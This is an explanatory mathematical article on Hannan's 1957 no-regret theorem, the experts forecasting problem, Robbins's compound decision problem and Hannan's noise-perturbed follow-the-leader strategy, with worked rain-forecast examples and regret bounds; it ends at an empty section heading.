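# Hannan's 1957 theorem, the experts problem and forecasting against adversarial outcomes

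## Forecasting when an opponent chooses the outcomes

In 1957 the mathematical statistician James Hannan published a theorem in game theory about a player who faces the same decision repeatedly. He proved that the player can do nearly as well, on average, as the best single choice in hindsight, whatever the opponent does, if the player learns the opponent's past moves and adds some randomness to the choices. Decades later, computer scientists posed the same task as a forecasting problem. Each day a forecaster hears from several advisers, called experts, and tries to do almost as well as the one who turns out to be best. The forecaster does not assume that the outcomes follow any probability distribution.

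The field that developed around this problem is called online learning. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, count Hannan's paper and a 1954 paper by Bellman as the first work on how best to predict an unknown sequence that an adversary may have chosen. Ordinary statistics assumes that the outcomes come from some distribution and judges a forecasting rule by its expected error under that distribution. Without a distribution, this expected error is undefined, so the forecaster needs a different measure of performance.

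### The game and its score

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain the game with daily rain forecasts. There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds, one round per day. On day $t$:

1. Each expert $i$ announces a probability of rain $f_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster, having heard all of them, commits to a forecast $p_t$.
3. The outcome $y_t$ appears: 1 if it rains, 0 if it stays dry.
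4. Every loss comes to light, the experts' as well as the forecaster's.

An expert here is any source of forecasts that someone can score, human or machine. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the experts work or whether they are any good. In the formal version of the game, the opponent even chooses the experts' forecasts, so they may be useless or copies of one another. Step 4 is a safe assumption for rain, since anyone who saw the weather can score every forecast, but it doesn't hold in every problem. A gambler at a row of slot machines, for example, learns only what the chosen machine paid.

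The loss $\ell(p,y)$ is the penalty for forecasting $p$ when the outcome is $y$, and it lies between 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the absolute loss $|p-y|$. Their reason for it is that a forecaster who tossed a coin with probability $p$ of "rain", and then announced a flat yes or no, would be wrong with probability exactly $|p-y|$. Total absolute loss is therefore an expected number of mistakes. Over $T$ rounds the forecaster and expert $i$ accumulate

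$$L_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t),\qquad L_{i,T}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_{i,t},y_t),$$

and the regret is the forecaster's total minus that of the best single expert:

$$R_T=L_T-\min_{1\le i\le N}L_{i,T}.$$

The average regret is $R_T/T$. A forecaster has the no-regret property, also called Hannan consistency, when

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{T}\le 0\quad\text{on every sequence of outcomes.}$$

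Despite the name, a no-regret forecaster may have large and growing regret, provided it grows more slowly than $T$. If regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, but the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The formula uses an upper limit because the average need not converge, and "at most zero" because regret can be negative. Suppose one expert is always right in odd rounds and always wrong in even rounds, and a second is the reverse. A forecaster who happened to pick the right expert each round would lose nothing while each expert lost about $T/2$, so the forecaster's regret would be about $-T/2$.

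The idea of regret is older than Hannan's theorem. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces it to Leonard Savage, who in 1951 proposed comparing the utility of an action with that of the best action for the state of the world that occurred. The word seems to come from John Milnor. Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion" and worried that it would suggest that the loss always becomes known, as it does every evening in the rain game. Hannan extended the comparison from a single decision to a sequence of them, although he expressed the benchmark through the Bayes envelope, the smallest loss any fixed action can achieve against a given distribution of the opponent's moves.

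### Six days with two experts

Take two experts, A and B, and a forecaster who simply averages their forecasts.

| Day | A | B | Forecaster | Outcome | A's loss | B's loss | Forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | rain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | dry | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | rain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | rain | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
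| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | dry | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | rain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Expert A has the smaller total, so the regret is $2.2-1.9=0.3$ and the average regret is $0.3/6=0.05$. Regret compares the forecaster with A over all six days, even though choosing the better expert each day would have given a loss of only 1.1.

An average regret of 0.05 isn't good enough here because it never shrinks. Under the absolute loss, the average of two forecasts has a loss midway between theirs, so this forecaster's regret is always half the gap between A's and B's total losses. If the same six days repeated a hundred times, the regret would be 30 and the average would still be 0.05. A no-regret forecaster has to give A more weight as the record builds up, and be ready to shift weight back to B if B overtakes.

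### Independent outcomes and arbitrary ones

The difficulty of forecasting depends on how the outcomes are generated. Suppose first that each day's weather is drawn independently from the same distribution, with a 70 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster who knew this would predict rain every day and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. One who doesn't know it can predict whichever outcome has been more common so far. After a few weeks, the observed share of rainy days is very probably above one half, and from then on the two forecasters nearly always agree. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Statistical Learning and Sequential Prediction*, note that the extra error of this majority rule, averaged over $T$ rounds, shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$. Past frequencies are a useful guide here because, by the law of large numbers, they are likely to be close to future ones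 over many days.

If an opponent chooses the weather and alternates dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one, a majority rule that breaks ties in favour of rain is wrong every day. Saying "rain" every day would have been wrong on only half of them, so the regret is $T/2$ and the average regret stays at one half. The majority rule is an instance of follow the leader, which chooses the action with the smallest total loss so far. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) says more generally that following the leader is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, but fails completely against an adversary. Hannan saw that fixing this involves randomness.

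Past averages can still be useful against an opponent. Orabona gives the example of a game in which the opponent picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the player guesses $x_t$, and the player's loss is $(x_t-y_t)^2$. Suppose first that the numbers are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The best guess is the mean, whose expected loss is $\sigma^2$ per round, so a natural measure of the player's failure over $T$ rounds is the expected total loss minus $\sigma^2T$, the expected total loss of the best fixed guess. Orabona then drops the distribution and makes the same comparison on the actual numbers, taking the player's total loss minus that of the single guess that would have done best. This difference is the regret, with every fixed number between 0 and 1 treated as an expert. A player who guesses the average of all past numbers keeps the regret below $4+4\ln T$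 on any sequence. For 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 32, or 0.03 per round.

Guessing the past average works here, though the majority vote failed, because the best fixed guess in hindsight changes slowly. That guess is a running average, and one new number can move the average of $t$ numbers by at most $1/t$, so it can change less and less as the game goes on. This holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past. In the rain game with yes-or-no forecasts, a single day can switch the majority rule's forecast from "dry" to "rain", and the opponent in the alternating sequence exploits that switch.

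Frey and colleagues study a case between the two extremes. Outcomes follow some joint distribution, so today's weather may depend on last week's, but the forecasts cannot influence it. The benchmark is a forecaster who knows that distribution in full. Frey and colleagues also point out that a fixed but unknown sequence is a limiting case of a random one, in which the distribution puts all its probability on a single sequence.

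### What "adversarial" means

The theory lets an adversary choose the outcomes so that its guarantees cover every sequence, even though nobody thinks the weather responds to forecasts. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, a 2011 paper on forecasting under change, allows the source of the observations to be deterministic, random or a deceitful adversary, and requires the forecaster to do well in all three cases. A guarantee that holds against someone trying to break it also holds for weather and share prices, so nobody has to check first whether the days are independent or the climate is stable.

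Dropping the assumption that outcomes come from a probability distribution sometimes weakens the regret guarantee only a little. In *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle*, Samanta, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) study regret with and without this assumption in one game. A learner assigns probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence and incurs a variant of the logarithmic loss, which, unlike the other losses in this section, has no upper limit. For independent draws, they compare the learner with the true distribution, in expectation. For arbitrary sequences, they compare the learner with the best fixed distribution in hindsight, on the worst sequence. They use a different algorithm for each case, and in both they prove an upper bound on regret that grows like $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The comparators differ, so the two bounds measure slightly different things, but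 in this game they grow at the same rate with or without the assumption.

### Why the promise has to be relative

A forecaster would rather promise accuracy than low regret. No forecaster can. Let a fair coin decide the weather each day. A forecast of $p$ has an expected absolute loss of

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $p$ is and however clever the reasoning behind it. Over $T$ days the expected total is $T/2$. A fair coin makes all $2^T$ sequences equally likely, so $T/2$ is also the forecaster's average loss across all of them, and at least one sequence must cost that much or more.

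The six-day example shows the same thing on a small scale. If the forecasts stay the same but rainy days become dry and dry days rainy, each loss turns into one minus itself. A now loses 4.1, B loses 3.5 and the forecaster loses 3.8, which is worse than a coin toss. The forecaster's two totals, 2.2 and 3.8, add up to 6, so anything gained on one sequence is lost on the reversed one. The regret is 0.3 both times, because the better expert's loss also rises by 1.6, from A's 1.9 to B's 3.5.

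Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues defend the relative goal by arguing that most sequences look random to both the forecaster and the experts. The forecaster can do no better than guess on these sequences, but even the best expert does poorly, so the forecaster can easily stay close to that benchmark. The difficult sequences are those with a pattern that one expert has spotted, because the forecaster must quickly identify and copy that expert. The argument works only if the number of experts is modest. With $2^T$ experts, one for each possible sequence, some expert would make no mistakes whatever the outcomes, so low regret would again require accuracy on every sequence, which is impossible.

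Rakhlin and Sridharan present a theorem of Thomas Cover that states exactly which error rates are achievable for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose every sequence of $T$ daily outcomes is given a target error rate, and changing one day's outcome moves the target by at most $1/T$. A forecaster can meet all the targets, in expectation over the forecaster's own random choices, if and only if the targets average at least one half across all $2^T$ sequences. Targets below one half on some sequences therefore require targets above one half on others. Suppose the target is the error rate of the better of two experts, "always rain" and "always dry". Its average is slightly below one half, because a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. Adding a margin of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ to every target raises the average to at least one half, and this margin is the average regret the forecaster is allowed.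 If 70 per cent of days are rainy, in whatever order, some forecaster can therefore be right on roughly 70 per cent of days.

The value of the relative guarantee depends on the experts. If all of them are bad, a no-regret forecaster may be just as bad and still meet the guarantee. Orabona concedes that a single best guess is the obvious comparator when one distribution generates the data, but that it is less clear whether any fixed choice is a suitable comparator on arbitrary sequences. With seasonal weather, for example, the best expert for the whole year may be mediocre in every month.

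### Two kinds of opponent

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole outcome sequence before play begins. An adaptive adversary can react to the forecaster's past choices, including the results of past random draws, but cannot see the current draw, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains.

The difference between an oblivious and an adaptive adversary matters only for a forecaster who randomises. Without random draws, an opponent who knows the forecasting rule can work out every future choice and write down a ruinous sequence of outcomes before the first day. When the forecaster does randomise, any probability in the no-regret guarantee comes from the forecaster's own draws, because the outcomes may be anything. Against an oblivious adversary, regret is the loss the forecaster would have saved by following the best expert throughout. Arora, Dekel and Tewari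 (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this interpretation fails against an adaptive adversary, who might have responded to that expert's choices with different outcomes.

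## What Hannan's Bayes risk measures

Hannan's 1957 paper is titled *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*. The Bayes risk is the smallest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve when the unknown state of the world is drawn from a known probability distribution, called the prior. Hannan's theorem has no prior. The term in the title comes from a statistical problem that Hannan's doctoral supervisor, Herbert Robbins, presented in 1950 and published in 1951.

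### Many tests, one total

Robbins considered a long list of $n$ independent tests. In test $i$, a statistician sees one number $X_i$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and must say whether its mean $\theta_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The means are fixed and unknown, and Robbins assumed nothing else about them. Performance is measured by the expected number of errors over the whole list. Robbins named this the compound decision problem. In *Two-Action Compound Decision Problems*, Johns gives the practical example of routine medical diagnosis, in which a doctor uses a diagnostic test to choose between two treatments for each of a series of patients.

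The obvious method is to treat each test separately and guess "$+1$" whenever $X_i$ is positive. This is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time whichever mean is true, so it produces about 159 errors in 1,000 tests.

Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 means are $+1$. A statistician who knew this would say "$+1$" more readily. Let $p$ be the share of means equal to $+1$, and let $F(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A rule that says "$+1$" whenever $X_i$ exceeds a threshold $c$ has an average error rate of

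$$p\,F(c-1)+(1-p)\,F(-c-1).$$

An observation $x$ is $e^{2x}$ times as likely under a mean of $+1$ as under $-1$, so the best rule is to guess $+1$ when $p\,e^{2x}>1-p$, that is, when $x$ exceeds the threshold $c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. For $p=0.9$ the threshold is about $-1.10$, and the expected number of errors falls from 159 to 70.

The same formula gives the Bayes risk of a single test whose mean is $+1$ with probability $p$. Yet nobody drew these means at random. The share $p$ enters because 900 tests have one error probability and 100 have another, and an average weights each by its share. Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, states this for any rule $t$ that treats every test alike. If $r(t,\theta)$ is the rule's expected loss when the true state is $\theta$, and $G_n(\theta)$ is the share of the $n$ tests with that state, then

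$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(t,\theta_i)=\sum_{\theta}G_n(\theta)\,r(t,\theta).$$

The right-hand side is a Bayes risk with the frequencies of the true states in the place of the prior.

The statistician doesn't know $p$ but can estimate it from the whole list. The average of all the observations has expected value $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so an average of 0.8 gives the estimate $p=0.9$. With 1,000 tests, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.016. One test's observation contains no information about another test's mean, but it helps to estimate $p$, which determines the threshold for every test. Robbins proved that as the list grows, the average error rate approaches the best that any single threshold could achieve, uniformly over all sequences of means.

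Expected errors fall overall but rise for some of the tests. They fall from 143 to 16 among the 900 tests with mean $+1$, and rise from 16 to 54 among the 100 with mean $-1$. If those 100 were patients with a rare disease, a doctor might well object to the total as a measure of success. When $p$ is one half, the best threshold is zero, so there is nothing to gain from estimating $p$.

Robbins also had a version in which the states come from an unknown prior, which became the field of empirical Bayes methods. In Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Hannan recalls that Robbins had both versions in 1950 but could give only one talk, and thought the compound problem would attract more attention. Robbins also wondered whether a statistician might do better by adopting a prior under which every possible number of $+1$s is equally likely, and so is every arrangement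 of a given number. Huang (1972), in *A Note on Robbins' Compound Decision Procedure*, showed that with two tests the resulting Bayes rule is worse than Robbins's in at least one case.

### From a list to a sequence

In Robbins's problem, the statistician sees all $n$ observations before making any decision, but a doctor can't wait for next year's patients before treating today's. In the sequential version, each decision may use only the observations made so far.

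Hannan came to this version through an interest in pooling information over time. He had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War, and in 1947 he took a statistics course from C. C. Craig at the University of Michigan. Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that Craig would rattle the coins in his pocket each day and challenge the class to make estimates about them, hoping to convince the students that Bayes' theorem had no meaningful use there. Hannan began to think about how one day's information might improve the next day's estimate. When he later raised the question with Robbins at the University of North Carolina, Robbins replied that one can estimate the frequencies of the states from the full set of data, but that the problem is harder with only the initial segment.

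One reason is that the benchmark's frequencies include rounds that haven't happened yet. If the first 500 means are $+1$ and the next 500 are $-1$, even a perfect tally after round 500 gives $p=1$, while the final value is one half.

Hannan's 1953 thesis dealt mostly with the version in which all the data arrive before any decisions are made. Hannan and Robbins published part of it in 1955 as *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions*, which extends Robbins's work from two normal distributions to any two known ones. By then Hannan had moved to Michigan State University, where he helped a colleague, Jerry Gaddum, prove something that the mathematician David Blackwell had sent. Hannan then generalised the work so far that Gaddum dropped out, and it became the 1957 paper on repeated games. Blackwell, who reached a related result by a different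 method, suggested where to publish the paper.

Vardeman's *O(N½) Convergence in the Finite State Restricted Risk Component Sequence Compound Decision* (1975) treats a repeated game as a special case of the statistical problem, in which the opponent's move is the true state and the player observes every past state exactly. Vardeman credits J. Van Ryzin with showing that in many statistical versions the player doesn't need to add noise, because the estimated frequencies are already noisy enough. In a game, the player knows the past frequencies without estimating them, so that noise is absent. A player who responds to the exact frequencies can then fail completely, as the majority rule does when the weather alternates.

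### The Bayes envelope

Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, restates Hannan's definitions for a game with finitely many moves. Let the opponent have $m$ possible moves and the player $N$ possible actions. The loss matrix $A$ has one row for each move and one column for each action, and $A^j$ is its $j$-th column. If the opponent's moves occur with frequencies $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$, the average loss of action $j$ is $xA^j=\sum_i x_iA_{ij}$. The Bayes envelope is the smallest of these averages:

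$$\varphi(x)=\min_{1\le j\le N} xA^j.$$

Mixing actions at random can't lower the Bayes risk, because the expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the losses of the actions in it. With counts in place of frequencies, the formula gives a total loss, since $\varphi(Tx)=T\varphi(x)$.

For binary prediction the loss matrix is

| | Predict 0 | Predict 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0 | 0 | 1 |
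| Outcome 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a share $p$ of the outcomes are ones, always predicting 0 has an average loss of $p$ and always predicting 1 has an average loss of $1-p$. The envelope is therefore $\min(p,1-p)$. With 7 ones in 10 rounds, the envelope is 0.3, which means 3 errors in total.

Plotted against $p$, this envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at $p=0$ to one half at $p=\tfrac12$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $p=1$. Each action contributes one straight line, and the envelope follows whichever line is lower. In Robbins's example, infinitely many thresholds each contribute a line, so the envelope is a smooth arch, with a height of 0.159 at $p=\tfrac12$ and 0.070 at $p=0.9$.

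Both curves are concave, meaning that a straight line joining two points on either curve never passes above it. The minimum of any set of linear functions is concave. Concavity means that splitting a sequence into blocks and choosing the best action for each can't increase the loss. Suppose that 7 of 10 rounds are ones, with five in the first five rounds and two in the last five. Choosing the best prediction for each block gives no errors in the first and 2 in the second, whereas the best single prediction for all ten rounds makes 3.

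### Why no prior is needed

Let $i_t$ be the opponent's move in round $t$, let $c_i$ be the number of times move $i$ occurred in $T$ rounds, and let $x=c/T$ be the realised frequencies. The total loss of the best fixed action is then

$$\min_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{i_t j}=\min_j\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_iA_{ij}$$
$$=\min_j\,cA^j=T\varphi(x).$$

The first line groups together the rounds in which the opponent made the same move, and the second applies the definition of the envelope. Hannan defined the modified regret as the player's total loss minus $T\varphi(x)$. By this identity, the modified regret equals the regret to the best fixed action.

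The "Bayes risk" in Hannan's title is therefore the average loss of the best fixed action on the moves that occurred, and the "prior" is a tally of those moves. The tally can still be read as a probability distribution. If one of the ten outcomes is drawn at random, it is a 1 with probability 0.7, so a guess of 1 is wrong with probability 0.3, which is the Bayes risk. The only randomness is in the draw, so the Bayes risk is the same whether a biased coin or a malicious opponent produced the seven ones.

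Gilliland's thesis, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* (1966), divides the modified regret by the number of rounds to get the average regret. It also keeps Hannan's distinction between weak and strong sequence games. Both have the same benchmark, but the player knows the number of rounds in advance only in the weak game.

A player who knew the final frequencies could match the envelope $\varphi$ exactly by repeating the best action for them in every round. Van Ryzin (1966), in *Repetitive Play in Finite Statistical Games with Unknown Distributions*, studies how close a statistician can come without that knowledge. The statistician sees Nature's past moves but has to estimate the distributions of the observations from earlier rounds. The average loss still approaches $\varphi$ at the realised frequencies, with no assumption about how Nature chooses its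 moves.

In Subert (1967), *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, the player knows even less, having neither the loss matrix nor Nature's moves and learning only the loss incurred in each round. Nature is an oblivious adversary. The player tries a random action less and less often, and otherwise takes the action with the smallest accumulated loss in those trials. The average loss still approaches the same envelope, in probability and uniformly over all sequences.

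### Experts in place of actions

An expert may forecast rain on Monday and dry weather on Tuesday, so a count of rainy and dry days doesn't determine the expert's total loss. To apply Hannan's definitions, we have to treat the list of every expert's loss in a round as the opponent's move. Each column of the matrix then stands for an expert, and the envelope is the total loss of the best expert.

Fractional losses fit the finite game if the opponent can randomise. On the first of the six days in the earlier table, expert A lost 0.2 and expert B lost 0.6. The same expected losses arise in a game where each expert is either right or wrong, if the opponent makes both wrong with probability 0.2, only B wrong with probability 0.4 and neither wrong with probability 0.4. Mixtures like this on all six days leave both experts' expected totals unchanged, so the envelope is A's 1.9 and the modified regret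 is again 0.3. Chen similarly translates losses of any size into random moves in a finite game to show that a two-expert rule Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1993 is a case of Hannan's strategy.

### A stricter benchmark for sequences with patterns

The Bayes envelope depends only on how often each outcome occurs, so shuffling the rounds leaves it unchanged. If the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ten rounds, the best fixed prediction makes 5 errors. A forecaster who also makes 5 errors has no regret, even though someone who predicted the alternating pattern would have made no errors.

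Johns objected that compound procedures could do better than the usual benchmark, and proposed stricter benchmarks that use dependencies between successive states. At Johns's suggestion, Swain developed these benchmarks for estimation in *Bounds and Rates of Convergence for the Extended Compound Estimation Problem* (1965). Gilliland and Hannan generalised and strengthened the results in *On an Extended Compound Decision Problem* (1969).

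These benchmarks are the $k$-extended envelopes. Instead of a fixed action, the comparison is with a fixed rule $s$ that chooses an action from the opponent's last $k-1$ moves:

$$\varphi_k=\min_s\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_{i_t,\;s(i_{t-k+1},\dots,i_{t-1})}.$$

For $k=1$ the rule has no memory, and $\varphi_1$ is the ordinary envelope total $T\varphi(x)$. For larger $k$, the rule can choose its action separately for each pattern of recent moves, so the minimum splits into parts. Vardeman proves that

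$$\varphi_k=\sum_{g}\varphi(c^{g}),$$

where $g$ runs over all patterns of $k-1$ moves and $c^{g}$ counts the moves that came directly after pattern $g$. In the alternating sequence, with a 1 just before the first round, every 0 leads to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. Both counts therefore have an envelope of zero, and the 2-extended envelope is 0 where the ordinary one is 5.

Lengthening the memory sometimes doesn't change the smallest possible number of errors until the memory reaches a certain length. The table gives this number for two sequences, each continuing a pattern that began before the first round.

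| Sequence | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 repeated, ten rounds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 repeated, nine rounds | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the nine-round sequence, a 0 is always followed by a 1, but a 1 is followed by a 1 three times and by a 0 three times. Knowing only the last outcome therefore does not lower the benchmark, while the last two outcomes always determine the next. The benchmark never rises with $k$, because a rule with a longer memory can ignore the extra outcome.

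Vardeman also shows that a player can approach the stricter benchmark by running a separate copy of Hannan's strategy for each pattern. Each copy uses only the rounds that followed its own pattern. Hannan had done something similar in the army, where forecasters searched old records for days with matching conditions and predicted what had typically happened the day after. Because each copy has fewer rounds to use, Vardeman's bound on the regret is larger than the original by a factor of $m^{(k-1)/2}$, which is 4 for binary outcomes and a memory of four rounds.

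Johns expected "most" sequences (the quotation marks are his) to show substantial dependencies between nearby states, so even a short memory would lower the benchmark significantly. This can't hold for most of the $2^T$ possible binary sequences, since nearly all of them look like coin tosses. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the best fixed prediction makes about 487 errors on average, and the best rule based on the last four tosses makes about 450. Both averages are below 500 only because the prediction or rule is chosen after the tosses are known. A forecaster who has to predict each toss in advance still expects 500 errors, so the expected regret rises from about 13 to about 50, close to the factor of 4 in Vardeman's bound. A longer memory helps only if recent moves improve predictions of the next one by enough to offset the extra regret.

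## Hannan's randomised way of following the leader

Follow the leader responds to the opponent's move frequencies so far, since the player can't know the final ones. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi note that this rule is also commonly called one-sided fictitious play. In ordinary fictitious play, both players respond to each other's past frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, both sets of frequencies then approach optimal play. In the one-sided version, only one player follows the rule, and the opponent is free to exploit it.

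### How follow the leader fails

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, give an example with two experts, A and B. In the first round, A loses 0 and B loses ½. After that, their losses alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Round | A's total so far | B's total so far | Leader | A's loss | B's loss | Player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 | ½ | 0 or ½ |
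| 2 | 0 | ½ | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | ½ | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1½ | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1½ | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every round after the first, the leader starts half a point ahead and loses a whole point. After 1,001 rounds, the player has lost at least 1,000, while A has lost 500 and B has lost 500½. The half point in the first round prevents later ties, so the result doesn't depend on how the player breaks ties.

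Li (2008), in *Strategies in Repeated Games*, calculates the exact loss when the player predicts a binary outcome and tosses a fair coin whenever zeros and ones are tied. Each return to a tie adds half an error to the player's expected loss. If ones stay ahead between two consecutive ties $2r$ rounds apart, the player tosses a coin in the first round, which adds half an error on average, and then predicts 1 until the next tie. These $2r$ rounds contain $r$ zeros, all after the first round, so the player expects $r+\tfrac12$ errors, while either fixed prediction makes $r$. If the sequence ends without a tie, the last unfinished stretch also adds half an error.

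On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a tie occurs after every second round. Over 10,000 rounds, the player therefore makes 7,500 errors on average, against 5,000 for the best fixed prediction. This excess of 0.25 errors per round is the largest possible in the long run under Li's tie-breaking rule.

Random outcomes produce far fewer ties. If a biased coin decides the outcomes, the counts almost surely stop tying eventually, so the total regret stops growing. With a fair coin, 10,000 tosses produce about 79 ties on average, which makes the expected regret about 40, or 0.004 per round.

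Kalai and Vempala give a similar bound for any number of experts with losses between 0 and 1: the regret of follow the leader is at most the number of times the leader changes. Regret doesn't grow in a round where the leader stays the same, because the player's loss equals the increase in the smallest total, and the player loses at most 1 in a round where the leader changes. In the earlier six-day example, a player who started with A and then followed the leader would have switched to B after day 2 and back to A after day 3, for a total loss of 2.3, which is 0.4 more than A's.

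### Why a deterministic choice can't work

The player can't avoid the trap by waiting until a new leader is well ahead before switching. Unless the player randomises, the opponent can still predict the next pick and give that expert a loss of 1 and every other expert a loss of 0.

The player loses $T$ over $T$ rounds. Each round adds exactly 1 to the experts' combined losses, so these also come to $T$, and the best of the $N$ experts has lost at most $T/N$. The regret is therefore at least

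$$T-\frac{T}{N}.$$

This is half of $T$ with two experts and nine tenths of $T$ with ten. Li suggests that Thomas Cover was perhaps the first to record, in 1967, that in binary prediction every deterministic player is wrong in every round on some sequence.

The argument applies only to a player who must pick a single expert. A forecaster who can announce a 50 per cent chance of rain every day has an absolute loss of only $T/2$, and someone who has to say "rain" or "dry" can get the same loss on average by tossing a fair coin each day. But coin tossing ignores the record, so the player would be wrong half the time even in a place where it always rains. The player needs to learn from the past while staying random enough to be unpredictable.

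### Adding noise to the record

Hannan's player responds to a slightly falsified record of the opponent's past moves. If the opponent has $m$ possible moves, round $t$ goes as follows:

1. Count how often each move occurred in the previous $t-1$ rounds, and write the counts as a vector $c_{t-1}$.
2. Draw $m$ independent numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, and write them as a vector $z$.
3. Multiply the draws by the noise scale $h_{t-1}=\sqrt{6(t-1)/m}$ and add them to the counts.
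4. Play the action with the smallest total loss against $c_{t-1}+h_{t-1}z$.

The player has no record of past moves in the first round, so the first choice is arbitrary. Adding the noise is like adding imaginary past moves to the record, with a different number of each kind.

Suppose that after 100 days a forecaster has seen 52 rainy days and 48 dry ones. With two possible outcomes, the noise scale is $\sqrt{300}\approx17.3$. If the draws are 0.2 for rain and 0.9 for dry, the forecaster adds 3.5 imaginary rainy days and 15.6 imaginary dry ones. The totals become 55.5 rainy days and 63.6 dry ones, so the forecaster says "dry". Other draws would leave rain ahead, and across all possible draws the forecaster has a 70 per cent chance of saying "rain".

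In general, if rain leads by $d$ days and $d$ is between 0 and the noise scale $h$, the forecaster says "rain" with probability

$$1-\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{d}{h}\right)^2.$$

If the lead is larger than $h$, the noise can't overturn it.

| Lead of rainy days | Probability of "rain" after 100 days | Probability of "rain" after 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
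| 10 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Between day 100 and day 10,000 the record grows a hundredfold, but the noise scale grows only tenfold. After 100 days, a lead of 18 days is enough to make the forecast certain. After 10,000 days, the forecaster needs a lead of 174, which is 5,087 rainy days against 4,913 dry ones. As the record grows, the forecaster therefore becomes more sensitive to small differences in frequency, while a single day changes the forecast less.

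This protects the forecaster when dry and rainy days alternate. In every even round, the outcome about to occur is one day behind, but that one-day gap raises the probability of error only from $\tfrac12$ to about $\tfrac12+1/h$. Over 10,000 rounds, Hannan's strategy makes about 5,057 errors on average, compared with 7,500 for the majority rule with coin tosses. An opponent who always chose the outcome the forecaster was less likely to predict would produce this alternating sequence.

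According to Li, Hannan studied games in which the player's move is a probability. In the example, a forecaster with absolute loss can therefore announce "70 per cent" without making a random draw. A player who must choose a single action needs a new draw each round if the opponent can react to earlier choices.

### Hannan's bound

Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suggest that other researchers failed to recognise the results in the 1957 paper because of its cryptic style and notation. Chen restates the main ones. By Hannan's Theorem 6, the strategy's expected modified regret on every sequence of moves, and for every $T$, lies between

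$$-\tfrac12\sqrt{6mT}\,|B|\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{6mT}\,|B|.$$

Here $|B|$ is the largest difference between the losses of two actions against the same move:

$$|B|=\max_{i,\,q,\,r}|A_{iq}-A_{ir}|.$$

For binary prediction, $m=2$ and $|B|=1$, so the upper bound after 10,000 rounds is $\sqrt{120{,}000}\approx346$ errors, or 0.035 per round. After a million rounds it is about 3,464 errors, or 0.0035 per round.

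The factor $|B|$ puts the bound in the same units as the losses. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 1 whatever the weather, and getting caught in the rain without one gives a loss of 5. The losses of the two actions differ by 1 on a dry day and by 4 on a rainy day, so $|B|=4$ and the bound after 10,000 days is about 1,386.

The lower bound limits how far the strategy can beat the best fixed action. If the weather came in long wet and dry spells, a forecaster who switched at the right times could make very few errors. Hannan's strategy can't match that forecaster, because in 10,000 rounds it makes at most 173 fewer errors, in expectation, than the best fixed prediction.

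Both bounds apply to the expected loss, averaged over the noise. If the opponent fixes the outcomes in advance and the player draws fresh noise in each round, the errors in different rounds are independent. The number of errors then has a standard deviation of at most $\tfrac12\sqrt T$, or 50 in 10,000 rounds.

### A player who sees one round ahead

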